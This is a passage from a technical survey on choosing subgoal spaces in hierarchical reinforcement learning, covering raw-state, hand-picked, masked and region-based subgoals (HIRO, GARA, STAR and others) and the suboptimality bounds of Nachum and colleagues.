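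Raw goals can also fail when the observation is small but does not include the agent's position. In *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019) ran HIRO's published code on Ant Gather with and without the ant's true x and y position, and found that HIRO needed the position to do well. Without it, the observation contains only the ant's internal readings and simulated lidar readings of the distance to the nearest apple and the nearest bomb in each of ten directions.

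They attribute the result to the kind of subgoal HIRO uses. For the manager to specify a movement to the left, the subgoal space needs a coordinate that changes predictably when the ant moves left. Joint angles do not provide one. Lidar readings change as the ant moves, but the change depends on the positions of the apples and bombs, which are random in each episode.

Hiding the position might also make the task itself harder, regardless of the subgoal space. But Li and colleagues' own method, HiPPO, learned Ant Gather from the same limited sensors. Its manager chooses among six numbered skills and needs no subgoal space. HiPPO also uses a different learning algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subgoal space. Still, HIRO's poor results with images also suggest that the choice of subgoal space matters.

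### When to start with raw goals

Raw goals are a sensible first choice when the observation is a short list of physical quantities that the worker can influence, including the position of whatever the task requires it to move. The designer should still remove clocks and fixed target locations, limit the range of each coordinate and check the units. These steps take little work, and using raw goals removes one possible cause of failure because there is no φ to train.

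*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a giant ant maze, HIQL performs about as well when its subgoals are complete states as when it uses its learned representation.

This may be partly because HIQL gives a reward of −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal, rather than rewarding the worker according to raw distance. A learned value function estimates the resulting return, and the worker learns to favor recorded actions that raised this estimate. The relative scale of meters, radians and velocities therefore no longer determines which of two near misses gets the higher reward.

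DSP, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, also uses states as subgoals but changes how the manager produces them. During training, the program takes a state from k steps later in a recorded trajectory and mixes it with random noise. A network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the state. To produce a subgoal, the manager starts from fresh noise and follows the learned directions. It also steers toward the final goal by using the difference between the directions predicted with and without that goal as input.

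Because the network imitates recorded states, it is less likely to propose subgoals the agent cannot reach, the problem HAC's tests were meant to address. DSP outperformed earlier methods on a range of navigation and manipulation tasks, with its largest advantage in mazes. These gains come from generating subgoals better, so they do not show that raw states are a better subgoal space than a good learned one.

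Learned spaces are still used for images, even with this kind of manager. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also generates subgoals from noise, but its manager outputs a learned encoding of the future state instead of the state itself. The paper introduces a new encoder to make subgoals easier to predict, particularly when the observations are pixels.

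## Hand-picking coordinates, and what the left-out ones are free to do

For a walking robot, designers usually build a partial-state space from the x and y position of its body. The worker is then free to move the legs in any way, but it is also free to change anything else that φ leaves out, including things the task may depend on.

### Why navigation tasks favor x and y

In their 2019 experiments, Nachum and colleagues compared learned subgoal spaces with a hand-made "oracle" space consisting of x and y position. The reward in their maze, push and fall tasks is also a distance in x and y, with height added in Ant Fall, so these two coordinates are enough to specify almost any place the task rewards.

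x and y are also popular partly because of the tests researchers choose. Gehring and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration*, observe that most benchmarks for hierarchical methods on simulated robots are variants of navigation, in which the main skill is moving the robot's center of mass. Good results with x and y on these benchmarks are weak evidence that the same coordinates would suit tasks that need a kick or a crouch.

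The ant's body also helps. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) note in *A tale of two goals* that the ant is so stable that its exact pose on arrival hardly matters in a maze. A humanoid that reaches the same spot may be in a pose from which it cannot reliably continue in every direction.

Some larger spaces behave much like position spaces in practice. HIRO's subgoals include joint angles, but Serris and colleagues cite an analysis by Gehring and colleagues showing that x and y dominate the worker's reward. As a result, the worker often learns to reach the position and ignore the joints. Including a coordinate in φ therefore doesn't guarantee that the worker will control it.

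The choice of coordinates also determines how work is divided between the manager and the worker. In Ant Block, where the ant has to push a small block across a room, Nachum and colleagues consider both the ant's position and the block's position suitable subgoal spaces. If subgoals specify the ant's position, the manager has to work out where the ant should walk to move the block the right way. If they specify the block's position, the manager only has to choose where the block should go, but the worker has to discover how to push it. The worker also gets no useful feedback until the ant touches the block, because the block's distance to the subgoal doesn't change before then.

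### The cost of one useless coordinate

Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Policy Learning Is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, took a hand-picked space that was known to work and altered it in controlled ways. In one of their two tasks, a simulated Fetch robot arm moves its gripper to a random location. In the other, it picks up an object and places it at a random location. The original goals were absolute x, y and z coordinates.

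They compared a one-level agent, which receives its goal directly from the task, with a two-level HAC agent, whose manager sets subgoals in the altered space. They ran each combination 100 times on reaching and 20 times on pick-and-place.

| Change to the x, y, z space | One-level agent | Two-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate two axes by 45 degrees | No effect | No effect |
| Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 | Slower learning | Negligible effect |
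| Add a fourth coordinate that is always 0 | No effect | No convergence in 100 epochs, compared with 10 epochs without it |

Rotations preserve distance, which explains the rotation result. If R is a rotation, then ‖Rφ(s) − Rg‖ = ‖φ(s) − g‖, so every state is exactly as far from its goal as before, and the success test gives the same results. The experiment shows that the networks can handle mixed axes in their inputs and outputs. It doesn't cover transformations that stretch the space, which alter the worker reward.

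The noise was small compared with the success tolerance of 0.1. When Dwiel and colleagues increased it, the reaching task eventually became unachievable.

The constant coordinate did by far the most damage. Dwiel and colleagues chose it to imitate an unused dimension in a learned latent space, but hand-picked spaces can have unused dimensions too. When a robot stacks two blocks, for example, the second block's coordinates are irrelevant while the robot moves the first.

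They attribute this to what the manager has to learn. Any subgoal whose fourth number is not 0 has an empty preimage, so the manager must learn that only a small part of its enlarged action space is valid. The one-level agent has no manager, so it doesn't have this difficulty.

To test this explanation, they removed the extra coordinate from the manager's goal but kept it in the subgoals the manager sends to the worker. None of ten runs converged. Training therefore still fails without the extra input to the manager, which fits the explanation. They had also implemented HAC's penalty for missed subgoals and its relabeling, but these were not enough to make training converge.

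The reported settings leave some doubt about the mechanism. The manager could choose values between −0.1 and 0.1 for each coordinate. If this range also applied to the fourth coordinate, a wrong value there made subgoals harder to reach but rarely impossible. With a fourth value of 0.08, for example, the arm still succeeded if its position error was at most 0.06. The one-level comparison doesn't fully rule out a problem with the worker either, because only the two-level worker had to handle goals with a nonzero fourth value.

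An error w in the constant coordinate would probably affect a distance reward less than HAC's success threshold. If d is the position error, the reward is −√(d² + w²), which still ranks states by d. But the feedback becomes weaker near the target. With w = 1, reducing d from 0.5 to 0 raises the reward by only 0.12, compared with 0.5 when w = 0.

### Two ways to reach the same point in Ant Push

Dropping coordinates avoids this problem but creates a different one, which Ant Push illustrates. Nachum and colleagues built the task from square cells 8 units wide. The open cells are centered at the following points, and walls fill the rest.

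| | x = −8 | x = 0 | x = 8 | x = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 16 | Wall | Open, contains the target (0, 19) | Wall | Wall |
| y = 8 | Open | Movable block | Open | Open |
| y = 0 | Open | Ant starts here | Wall | Wall |

Suppose the manager sets the subgoal (0, 8) at the start. The ant can walk straight ahead and push the block into the top cell. It can also walk left, then up, and push the block to the right. Both routes can end with the ant at (0, 8), so both earn the maximum worker reward of 0.

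If the ant pushes the block to the right, the way to the target is open. If it pushes the block straight ahead, the block fills the target's cell, and the ant can't bring the block back because it can touch only the near side.

The distance reward even favors the bad route. The straight walk to (0, 8) is 8 units long, while the detour is 24. On the detour, the ant is 11.3 units from the subgoal when it reaches (−8, 0), and it has to walk 16 units, to (−8, 8), before it is back to its starting distance of 8.

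The manager can still solve the task with x and y alone by choosing the subgoals (−8, 0), (−8, 8) and (0, 8) in that order. Once the ant is at (−8, 8), heading for (0, 8) pushes the block to the right, so the same subgoal is harmful from one starting point and useful from another. This is why the behavior mapping Ψ takes both the state and the subgoal as inputs, and why knowing what φ leaves out isn't enough to tell whether a space is good enough.

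### Left out, unobserved or moving by itself

When the worker mishandles some part of the environment, the fix depends on why the subgoals don't cover that part.

| Why subgoals don't cover it | Example | Can the policies respond to it? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ drops it | Whether the ant is upright | Yes, both observe it | Add it to φ |
| The observation lacks it | The block in Ant Push | Only through indirect clues | Add a sensor or a memory |
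| The worker cannot control it | A moving platform | Yes, if they observe it | Specify when to arrive |

Mistakes in Ant Push are hard to recognize because the observation omits the block's position. An ant at (0, 8) may have the same position and pose whether it pushed the block right or straight ahead. Whatever φ is, a manager without memory would choose the same next subgoal in both cases, although it can succeed in only one.

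To handle environments where things move by themselves, Gürtler and colleagues split the state into sᶜ, the part the agent controls directly, and sᵉ, the rest of the environment. If subgoals included sᵉ, the manager would have to learn how the whole environment moves before it could propose feasible subgoals. They therefore restrict subgoals to sᶜ, which also makes the worker's skills easier to reuse in related tasks.

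This restriction causes a problem when the algorithm relabels old experience. Suppose a platform moves one unit per step, and the worker needs 20 steps to reach a subgoal early in training but only 12 later. Relabeling can store both attempts under the same subgoal, even though the platform's final positions are 8 units apart. The manager's data therefore keeps changing as the worker gets faster.

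The arrival times that the manager sets in HiTS remove this variation. Gürtler and colleagues prove that, with relabeling, the manager's transitions then follow a fixed distribution, provided that the rest of the environment evolves independently of the agent:

p(sᵉ′ | sᵉ, sᶜ, a) = p(sᵉ′ | sᵉ).

Here sᵉ′ is the next value of sᵉ. Under this condition, the elapsed time determines the distribution of sᵉ, so the subgoal doesn't have to specify it. The condition fails whenever the agent touches something, but they argue that contact is often brief and that the manager can learn to time its subgoals around it. This approach is a poor fit for the block in Ant Push because the block moves only when the ant pushes it, so its position depends on the ant's route and not on the elapsed time.

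### Workers that arrive in the wrong state

Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025), in an earlier version of *A tale of two goals*, measured what happens when a worker pursues position-only subgoals one at a time. In one task, a car drives forward through corridors at a constant speed, can only steer, and gets stuck if it hits a wall. A hand-built planner supplies x, y subgoals on the way to each of five test destinations.

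A worker that saw only its current subgoal leveled off at a 20% success rate. In a typical run, it reached the second subgoal at an angle from which it was too late to turn. An agent given only the final destination reached slightly more than half of the destinations, so the position subgoals lowered performance here.

The damage was milder in two other tasks. A ball in a maze arrived at its subgoals too fast and bounced off the walls, but it still completed long sequences. A cart balancing a pole took longer to reach its destination because it slowed down before every subgoal, where its training had rewarded it for staying.

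Serris and colleagues fixed these problems without adding heading or speed to the subgoals. They gave the worker its next two subgoals and a reward of 1 for reaching each, so a bad arrival at the first reduced its expected reward from the second. The car then reached all five destinations. In the 2026 version, which adds locomotion tasks, they report that workers with two subgoals generally performed as well as or better than workers with one, with less training data. Two may not be enough if the way the worker reaches one subgoal causes trouble several subgoals later.

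*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) gives a more drastic example, in which a one-legged hopper's goals specified only its x position. The policies used a planner's subgoals during training but received only the final goal afterward. One method encouraged the policy to take the same action for a distant goal as for a subgoal halfway there, and the hopper learned to jump toward the goal but then could not recover its balance. Policies trained with two other methods, which rewarded progress through the whole sequence of subgoals, completed the task with the same position-only goals.

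HIRO's worker also has no incentive to reach its target in a state that suits the next subgoal. When Nachum and colleagues store a step of the worker's experience, they pair the next state with the same target, adjusted for the ant's movement, even if the manager is about to choose a new one. The worker therefore learns to reach a target and stay near it.

### When the manager can compensate

The planners in the experiments by Serris and colleagues were fixed, so they could not learn to avoid subgoals that led to bad arrivals. A manager trained on the task reward can, because its estimate of the return from choosing a subgoal should fall if that subgoal has side effects that reduce later rewards.

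This incentive is strong in Ant Push. An ant stuck behind the block stays more than 7 units from the target, so it loses more than 7 points of task reward at every remaining step. If 200 steps remain, that comes to over 1,400 points before discounting. HIRO's high success rate on this task shows that a manager can learn to avoid the trap without a coordinate for the block.

This kind of learning requires a task reward that reflects the damage. In HIRO's navigation tasks, success depends only on the ant's final position, so an ant that tips over as it arrives still succeeds. If the ant broke something along the way without hindering its own progress, the manager would have no reason to choose a different route.

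The manager also needs a subgoal that makes the worker arrive in a better state. Suppose a robot gripper carries an open cup, the subgoals are x, y, z positions, and the worker has learned to tilt the cup because this lets it move slightly faster. The task reward may penalize every spill, but the manager's subgoals can't specify that the cup stay upright. If the worker tilts the cup on the way to every position, the manager can only choose between spilling and leaving the cup where it is. Approaching from a different side, which solves the problem in Ant Push, doesn't help here.

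Compensation can also limit what the hierarchy learns. Serris and colleagues point out that many methods restrict the manager to subgoals the current worker can reach. This keeps the manager's plans feasible but may exclude good plans that a more capable worker could carry out.

Another option is to assume that this kind of damage cannot happen. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-picked resources as subgoals, such as having wood, stone or a pickaxe in a crafting game. It leaves out the player's position and assumes that a subgoal, once achieved, stays achieved. This is reasonable for a permanent skill or tool, but it would fail in a game where making one tool used up the wood needed for another.

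A designer can instead penalize the worker directly for side effects:

r = −‖φ(s′) − g‖ − λ‖u(s′) − u(s₀)‖.

Here u(s) contains the excluded coordinates that the worker should leave alone, s₀ is the state in which the manager chose g, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The manager doesn't have to choose target values for these coordinates, so its action space stays small. But the penalty depends only on how much the coordinates change. In Ant Push, the useful push and the harmful one can both move the block by about 8 units, so penalizing its movement would discourage them equally. The penalty works better for things that the task never requires the robot to move.

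### Different coordinates for different tasks

Gehring and colleagues tested how much the best choice of coordinates depends on the task. Their simulated two-legged walker had five features that could serve as goals: its forward position, its height, the rotation of its torso, and the position of each foot relative to its body. These give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty subsets. They trained one worker on all 31 subsets in an empty environment, with an extra input that marked which features were in the goal. They then trained managers on seven tasks.

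No subset was best on every task. Forward position, height and torso rotation together worked well on most tasks, but did poorly at crossing gaps and at kicking a ball into a goal, which required control over the feet. Using all five features allowed some progress on every task, but smaller subsets usually did better.

Gehring and colleagues also trained a manager that picks both the subset and the target values at each decision. The table shows average returns over nine runs. The best fixed subset was chosen separately for each task after testing all 31 subsets.

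| Task | All five features | Best fixed subset | Subset chosen by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Limbo | 11.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| Hurdles and limbo | 10.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Stairs | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Gaps | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| Kicking a ball | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Balancing a pole | 789.5 | 868.2 | 876.0 |

The differences on gaps are small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were about 9 to 11. The advantage on stairs and kicking is clearer. On the stairs, the manager mostly set targets for the torso on the way up and controlled the right foot on the way down, when balance was harder. A fixed subset does not allow this switch during an episode.

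The best subset also depends on the robot. With a 21-joint humanoid, the full feature set was the best fixed choice on hurdles and stairs, but a smaller space of forward position and torso lean worked better on limbo.

*InterPrior* (2026) applies the same idea to richer goals, training a controller for simulated people who handle objects. Each goal has the same format as a full observation, and a binary mask determines which parts of it the controller receives. During training, the mask hides random combinations of human, object and contact features, so the controller receives many kinds of partial goals. When the mask hides a body part, it hides that part's position, orientation and velocity together, usually for many steps.

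In a manager-worker system, the corresponding distance reward is −‖m ⊙ (φ(s′) − g)‖, where m contains a 1 for each coordinate that counts and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A manager could then specify the cup's angle while the gripper carries it and leave the angle free once the cup is empty. The manager would have to learn when each coordinate matters, and it could still specify only coordinates that the designer included in φ.

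## Using regions of the state space as subgoals

A region can restrict a coordinate to a range, whereas a mask can only count it or ignore it. The subgoal "x between 0 and 4, y between 4 and 8, moving right" fixes the position to within a few units, constrains only the sign of one velocity, and leaves everything else free. The worker succeeds if it ends up anywhere in that region.

Here φ maps each state to the region that contains it, so the region is the subgoal's preimage. Each subgoal therefore includes its own tolerance. Unlike a fixed threshold ε, a region can be wide in an open room and narrow near a doorway.

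Sets also make relabeling less strict. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, a stored state counts as a success for the whole set of states that share its values on chosen variables, not just for that exact state. This relabeling improved the performance of five offline learning methods.

The hard part is deciding where one region should end and the next begin.

### How GARA draws its regions

*Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) introduced GARA, which learns the regions while training the manager and the worker.

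1. All states start in a single region. After some exploration, a clustering algorithm separates the frequently visited states from the rest.
2. The manager picks a target region, and the worker has c steps to get there. The worker's reward depends on the task reward and on whether it is inside the target.
3. A small neural network learns to predict where the worker will be after c steps, given its starting state and the target region.
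4. After an episode, GARA takes each pair of regions that the agent has just traveled between. If the network's error for that pair has settled, GARA estimates where the worker would end up from every state in the starting region.
5. If only some of those states lead to the target, GARA halves the starting region along one coordinate and repeats the test on each half.

Every region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. This makes step 4 feasible, because the verification tool Ai2 can pass a whole box through the network and enclose all the resulting predictions in another set. GARA then checks what share of that set's volume lies inside the target. It treats the target as reachable if the share is high and unreachable if it is low, and makes a split if the share is in between.

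A shorter paper on the method, *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (2023), gives the clearest form of the condition that the regions should satisfy. Let R(G, G′) be the set of states in which the worker ends up if it starts anywhere in G and heads for G′ for c steps. Then, for every pair of regions,

R(G, G′) ⊆ G′ or R(G, G′) ∩ G′ = ∅.

If either every state in region G leads to region G′ or none does, the manager only needs to know which region the agent is in to predict whether a command will work.

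### A two-room example

Suppose two rooms, each 8 units high, lie side by side. The left room covers x from 0 to 8 and the right room x from 8 to 16. The wall between them has an opening from y = 4 to y = 8. The worker moves 2 units per step, and c is 5. So far, the worker has only learned to head straight right when the target is the right room.

| Start | Position after 5 steps | In the right room? |
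|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | (11, 6) | Yes |
| (7, 5) | (16, 5), against the far wall | Yes |
| (1, 2) | (8, 2), against the dividing wall | No |

The left room fails the condition because some of its states lead to the right room and others do not. Splitting the room in half at y = 4 fixes this, since every state in the upper half leads to the right room and no state in the lower half does. The manager can then send the worker to the upper half first and to the right room next.

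The choice of which coordinate to split affects the number of regions. If the algorithm first halves the room at x = 4, both halves are still mixed and each needs another split, which leaves four regions instead of two.

The result also depends on how good the worker is. A better worker could go up and then right. If it moved parallel to the walls and could travel 10 units, it would fail to reach the right room only when it started in the corner where x + y < 2. The true border would then be a diagonal line, which boxes can only approximate. GARA splits a region only after the worker's behavior has settled, but it never merges regions, so a border caused by the worker's early weakness stays in place after the worker improves.

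### GARA's results in small mazes

Zadem and colleagues tested GARA on a U-shaped maze, where the state consisted of the agent's x and y positions and its velocity along each axis. The agent earned a reward only at the exit. In one run, clustering first marked off the left half of the maze. GARA then split that half by height and horizontal velocity, which isolated the states where the agent was in the top-left corner and already moving right. These states are a good starting point for crossing into the right half.

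This split depends on velocity, which a designer who kept only x and y would have left out. GARA kept all four coordinates but used velocity only where it affected what the worker could reach.

Over 20 runs, GARA's success rate came close to that of a hierarchy with hand-drawn regions. Three methods that used raw states as subgoals, including HIRO, did not learn the task in the same time. GARA also learned a four-room maze better when it started with the regions from the U-maze than when it started from scratch, while HIRO gained nothing from transferring its manager's network. In a larger N-shaped maze, GARA with transferred regions outperformed the hierarchy with hand-drawn regions, which divided the middle of the maze too coarsely.

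These mazes suit the method. The worker chooses among four accelerations and can leave a room in about five steps, so a poorly trained worker can reach even a large region.

### STAR adds a level between the manager and the worker

Early in training, regions are large and often far away. A worker that first has to learn to walk may never reach one, and GARA has no easier subgoal to assign. *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2024) addresses this with STAR, which has three levels.

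| Level | What it chooses | How often | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A region | Every 30 steps | The task reward |
| Middle | A point on the way to the region | Every 10 steps | Minus the distance to the region's center |
| Bottom | An action | Every step | Minus the distance to the point |

The regions develop as in GARA, but the middle level's reward depends on distance to the region's center. Suppose a region covers x from 0 to 16 and y from 0 to 4, so that its center is (8, 2). The state (1, 2) is inside the region but 7 units from the center. The state (8, 5) is outside but only 3 units from the center, so it earns more. This reward gives up part of the advantage of using regions, which is that they define explicitly which states are close enough to count as reaching the subgoal.

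### What STAR's regret bound guarantees

Zadem and colleagues also bound the return that a hierarchy can lose by using regions instead of exact states, a discrete counterpart to the bound that Nachum and colleagues derived for continuous learned spaces. Let m be the number of decisions the manager needs to reach the goal, R_max the farthest the state can move in one step, and B the largest distance between two states in the same region. The loss is then at most

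(c·R_max + B) · (1 − γ^(mc+1)) / (1 − γ).

The bound comes from comparing the optimal path through exact subgoals with the worst path that visits the same regions in the same order. Every c steps, both paths are in the same region and therefore at most B apart. In between, the distance between them can grow by up to 2R_max per step, but it must shrink back to at most B by the next shared region. The largest possible gap is therefore c·R_max + B, halfway between the two regions. Because the task reward is minus the distance to the goal, the loss at each step is at most this gap, and the last factor in the bound comes from summing the discounted losses.

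If the regions have no maximum size, the paths only have to come together at the end. The loss is then at most

Σ γ^i (2·min(i, mc − i)·R_max + ε), summed over i = 0, …, mc,

where ε is the largest difference in reward between the goal and any other state in the final region.

Both results assume a deterministic environment, optimal policies at both levels, and consecutive regions on the optimal path that already satisfy the reachability condition. A second theorem states that a finite number of correct splits produces such regions, but in STAR a learned network's predictions determine where to split. The proof uses a lower-level reward of 1 inside the target region and 0 outside. Zadem and colleagues replaced this with a reward based on distance to the region's center because the binary reward is hard to learn from.

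The bound is loose at the scale of the ant tasks. If the ant moves at most 0.2 units per step, c is 30 and the regions are squares with sides of 8 units, the bound allows a loss of 6 + 11.3 = 17.3 at every step before discounting, in a maze only 24 units wide. Shrinking the sides to 2 units lowers the allowed loss to 8.8, but splitting the regions further cannot bring it below 6, because c·R_max does not depend on the regions.

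### STAR on the ant tasks

On average over 10 runs, STAR learned faster and reached a higher success rate than four other methods on Ant Maze, Ant Fall and a new task called Ant Maze Cam. In Ant Maze Cam, a block closes the upper half of the maze until the ant stands in a certain area and faces a camera. The ant gets no extra reward for doing this.

GARA could not solve Ant Maze, the easiest of the three, but HIRO made progress there. GARA had done better than HIRO in the small mazes, and this reversal supports the explanation that large, distant regions were holding GARA back. The result does not show how much the regions contribute to STAR's success, since Zadem and colleagues did not test a three-level hierarchy without regions.

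A designer can map the learned regions and see which subgoals the manager sets, which is much harder with a list of latent numbers. In Ant Maze, the regions became finer around the tight corners. In Ant Fall, the top level came to favor the region just behind the movable block, and STAR split the space above the chasm by height.

STAR found these regions in a few hand-picked coordinates rather than in the ant's full 30-dimensional state. Zadem and colleagues chose the coordinates for each task: x and y for Ant Maze; x, y and z for Ant Fall; and x, y and three orientation angles for Ant Maze Cam. HIRO also received hand-picked coordinates, so the comparison is fair on this point, but STAR still requires someone to choose them.

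This helps because the number of possible boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving the range of every coordinate once produces 4 boxes in two dimensions, 32 in five and more than a billion in thirty. GARA and STAR would not create all of these boxes, because they split regions only where they find mixed outcomes, and STAR also sets a minimum region size. But the top level stores a value for each pair of current and target regions, so 1,000 regions require a million entries. Zadem and colleagues expected boxes to be insufficient in higher dimensions when they published GARA, and STAR's experiments do not test this.

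### Regions that an expert supplies

A user who knows the environment can specify the regions by hand. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) plans over regions specified this way and leaves discovering them to future work. It trains a separate policy for each transition between regions, so it needs a lot of training when there are many regions.

*Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) uses a single worker for all transitions between abstract states. The expert supplies φ and a simple model of which abstract states connect. A shortest-path planner chooses the subgoals, so there is no manager to train. At each step, the planner finds a route from the current abstract state to the goal and gives the worker the next abstract state on that route as its subgoal.

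The worker's reward is

r + γV(φ(s′)) − V(φ(s)),

where r is the task reward and V is minus the remaining cost of the planned route. Crossing into a region closer to the goal raises V, and moving back lowers it. This form of reward shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Since the worker also receives the task reward, it can learn to ignore a bad subgoal, and Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that with unlimited training even a poor set of regions costs no return.

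When training is limited, performance depends heavily on how the regions are chosen. Tests on continuous versions of grid-world tasks compared regions made of grid cells with regions made of whole rooms. Both worked when the agent had to fetch a key and open a door. In a U-shaped maze and a field of lava obstacles, the room abstraction performed poorly because each environment was a single room, which left the planner almost no intermediate progress to reward. With grid cells, the worker also solved over 90% of mazes that had more walls than it had seen in training.

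Subgoals helped beyond the shaped reward. An agent with the same reward and no subgoals did equally well in the U-shaped maze but struggled when the layout changed between episodes.

Hand-drawn regions can fail GARA's reachability condition too. In the first grid that Jewett and Saisubramanian considered, a locked door filled a whole cell, although the door itself was thinner. An agent in that cell could be on either side of the door, and from one side it could not reach the planner's next subgoal. They fixed this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighboring cell. Checking whether every state in a region can reach the next region would reveal such errors before training.

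### Learning which goals contain others

In GARA, each state belongs to exactly one region at a time, so the manager cannot choose between a precise target and a broad one in the same place. *Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* (Wurzberger, Gottwald and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a method that instead learns a latent space containing both specific and general goals. For example, "this corner" and "any corner" can both be points in the space, which also represents that the first is a case of the second.

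Ordinary distance cannot express this relation because it is symmetric, while "this corner" is a subset of "any corner" but not the reverse. An earlier workshop abstract by Wurzberger, Gottwald and Braun, *Contrastive Goal Representation Learning for Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning*, describes how a learned energy function E can represent the direction of the relation. A recurrent network encodes sequences of observations as latent goals, and training pushes E(a, b) toward 0 if goal a comes from part of the sequence that produced goal b. For instance, if b encodes observations 1 to 10 of a walk through a room and a encodes observations 4 to 6, E(a, b) should be close to 0.

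The same function can combine goals. The union of goals a and b is the smallest goal g for which E(a, g) and E(b, g) are both near 0, and an optimizer can search for it. The intersection is the largest goal that lies within both a and b.

In navigation and robotic manipulation tests, agents with this goal space succeeded more often and generalized better to new tasks than agents that could use only observations as goals. The approach avoids dividing the state space into boxes, but its goals are somewhat harder to interpret. A designer can read a box's limits from its coordinates but has to query E to find out what a latent goal includes.

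### What a region leaves to the worker

A region limits where the worker ends up but leaves open how it gets there and which of the region's states it reaches. The worker can therefore still arrive in a way that blocks the next subgoal, which is the problem that Serris and colleagues studied. GARA's splitting rule addresses part of this problem. If arriving in a corner at the wrong velocity prevents the worker from reaching the next room, then the worker can reach that room from some of the corner's states but not others, and GARA can separate these states by velocity.

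Splitting a region can separate states only by the coordinates that define the region. STAR defines its regions in Ant Maze by x and y, so no split can separate an upright ant from one on its back.

The rule also detects only damage that changes which regions the worker can reach. A gripper that spills its cup can still move to every later position, so a region containing both full-cup and empty-cup states passes the test, even if the cup's contents are included in the space being divided. The designer would have to separate those states by hand.

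## How much return a lossy subgoal space can cost

A manager can obtain only the behaviors that some subgoal produces. Klissarov and colleagues illustrate this limit with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the agent from learning the motor control, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual movement.

In their 2019 paper, Nachum and colleagues put a bound on the return that an agent can lose in this way. Let Π be the set of behaviors the worker could carry out between two manager decisions, where each behavior is a policy for c steps. Now compare two managers, both optimal. The first may pick any behavior in Π. The second may pick only subgoals, so in state s it can obtain only the behaviors Ψ(s, g). The suboptimality of Ψ is the largest gap between their expected returns:

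SubOpt(Ψ) = max over s of [V*(s) − V_hier(s)].

Here V*(s) is the expected return from state s with a free choice of behavior, and V_hier(s) is the expected return with subgoals.

The size of Π affects what this number means. If Π contains every c-step policy, V* is the best return possible in the environment. If Π contains only fixed sequences of c actions, V* is the best return for an agent that commits to c actions at a time, so a suboptimality of zero is a weaker result.

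The representation φ affects the return only through Ψ, so it does not appear in the definition. Computing the suboptimality directly would require solving the task both with and without subgoals. The theory replaces that computation with a condition on φ.

### The bound for one-step subgoals

Suppose first that c = 1, so a behavior is a single action. The inverse goal model η(s, a) returns the subgoal that comes closest to producing the effect of action a in state s. Given that subgoal, the worker takes action ã = Ψ(s, η(s, a)). The action ã can differ from a, as long as it leads to nearly the same next states.

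Nachum and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the total variation between the next-state distributions of a and ã is at most ε for every state and action, then

SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ 2γR_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward.

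A small ε can greatly reduce the return. Suppose an ant stands on a ledge where it receives a reward of 1 per step, above a pit where it would receive −1 per step and could never leave. One action always keeps the ant in place, but under the best available subgoal it slips off with probability 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.99, the expected return falls from 100 to about 0.5. The bound allows a loss of 198, about twice the actual loss and close to the maximum possible loss of 200.

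The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because the worker can make an error at any step, and each error can reduce the reward at later steps.

### The bound for subgoals that last c steps

For longer subgoals, let ε_k be the total variation between the states that the intended behavior and its substitute reach after k steps. The theorem uses a weighted average of ε₁ to ε_c. The weights are γ^(k−1) for k < c and γ^(c−1)/(1 − γ) for the last step, and they sum to 1/(1 − γ). If the average is at most ε for every starting state and behavior, the bound becomes

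SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ 2γR_max ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^c)).

An error in the last state matters most because the manager's next decision starts there. An earlier error affects only the reward for that step, provided that the worker still ends up in the right state.

The proof has three steps.

1. Take the optimal manager that picks behaviors directly. Whenever it picks π in state s, let an imitator issue the subgoal η(s, π) instead. The best subgoal manager does at least as well as the imitator, so the imitator's loss is an upper limit on the suboptimality.
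2. Compare how often the two visit each state, with later visits discounted. Errors add up from one decision to the next, but each decision counts for γ^c times as much as the one before. The absolute differences in visit frequency therefore sum to at most 2γε/(1 − γ^c).
3. The return is the average reward under these visit frequencies, divided by 1 − γ. The two returns can therefore differ by at most R_max/(1 − γ) times the total from step 2.

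### Turning the bound into a condition on φ

The number ε still depends on what the worker does. To obtain a condition on φ itself, Nachum and colleagues define a model that predicts the next state using φ:

K(s′ | s, a) ∝ ρ(s′) exp(−D(φ(s′), η(s, a))).

Here ρ is a reference distribution over states, and D is the distance in the subgoal space. K gives high probability to states that are common under ρ and that φ maps close to η(s, a).

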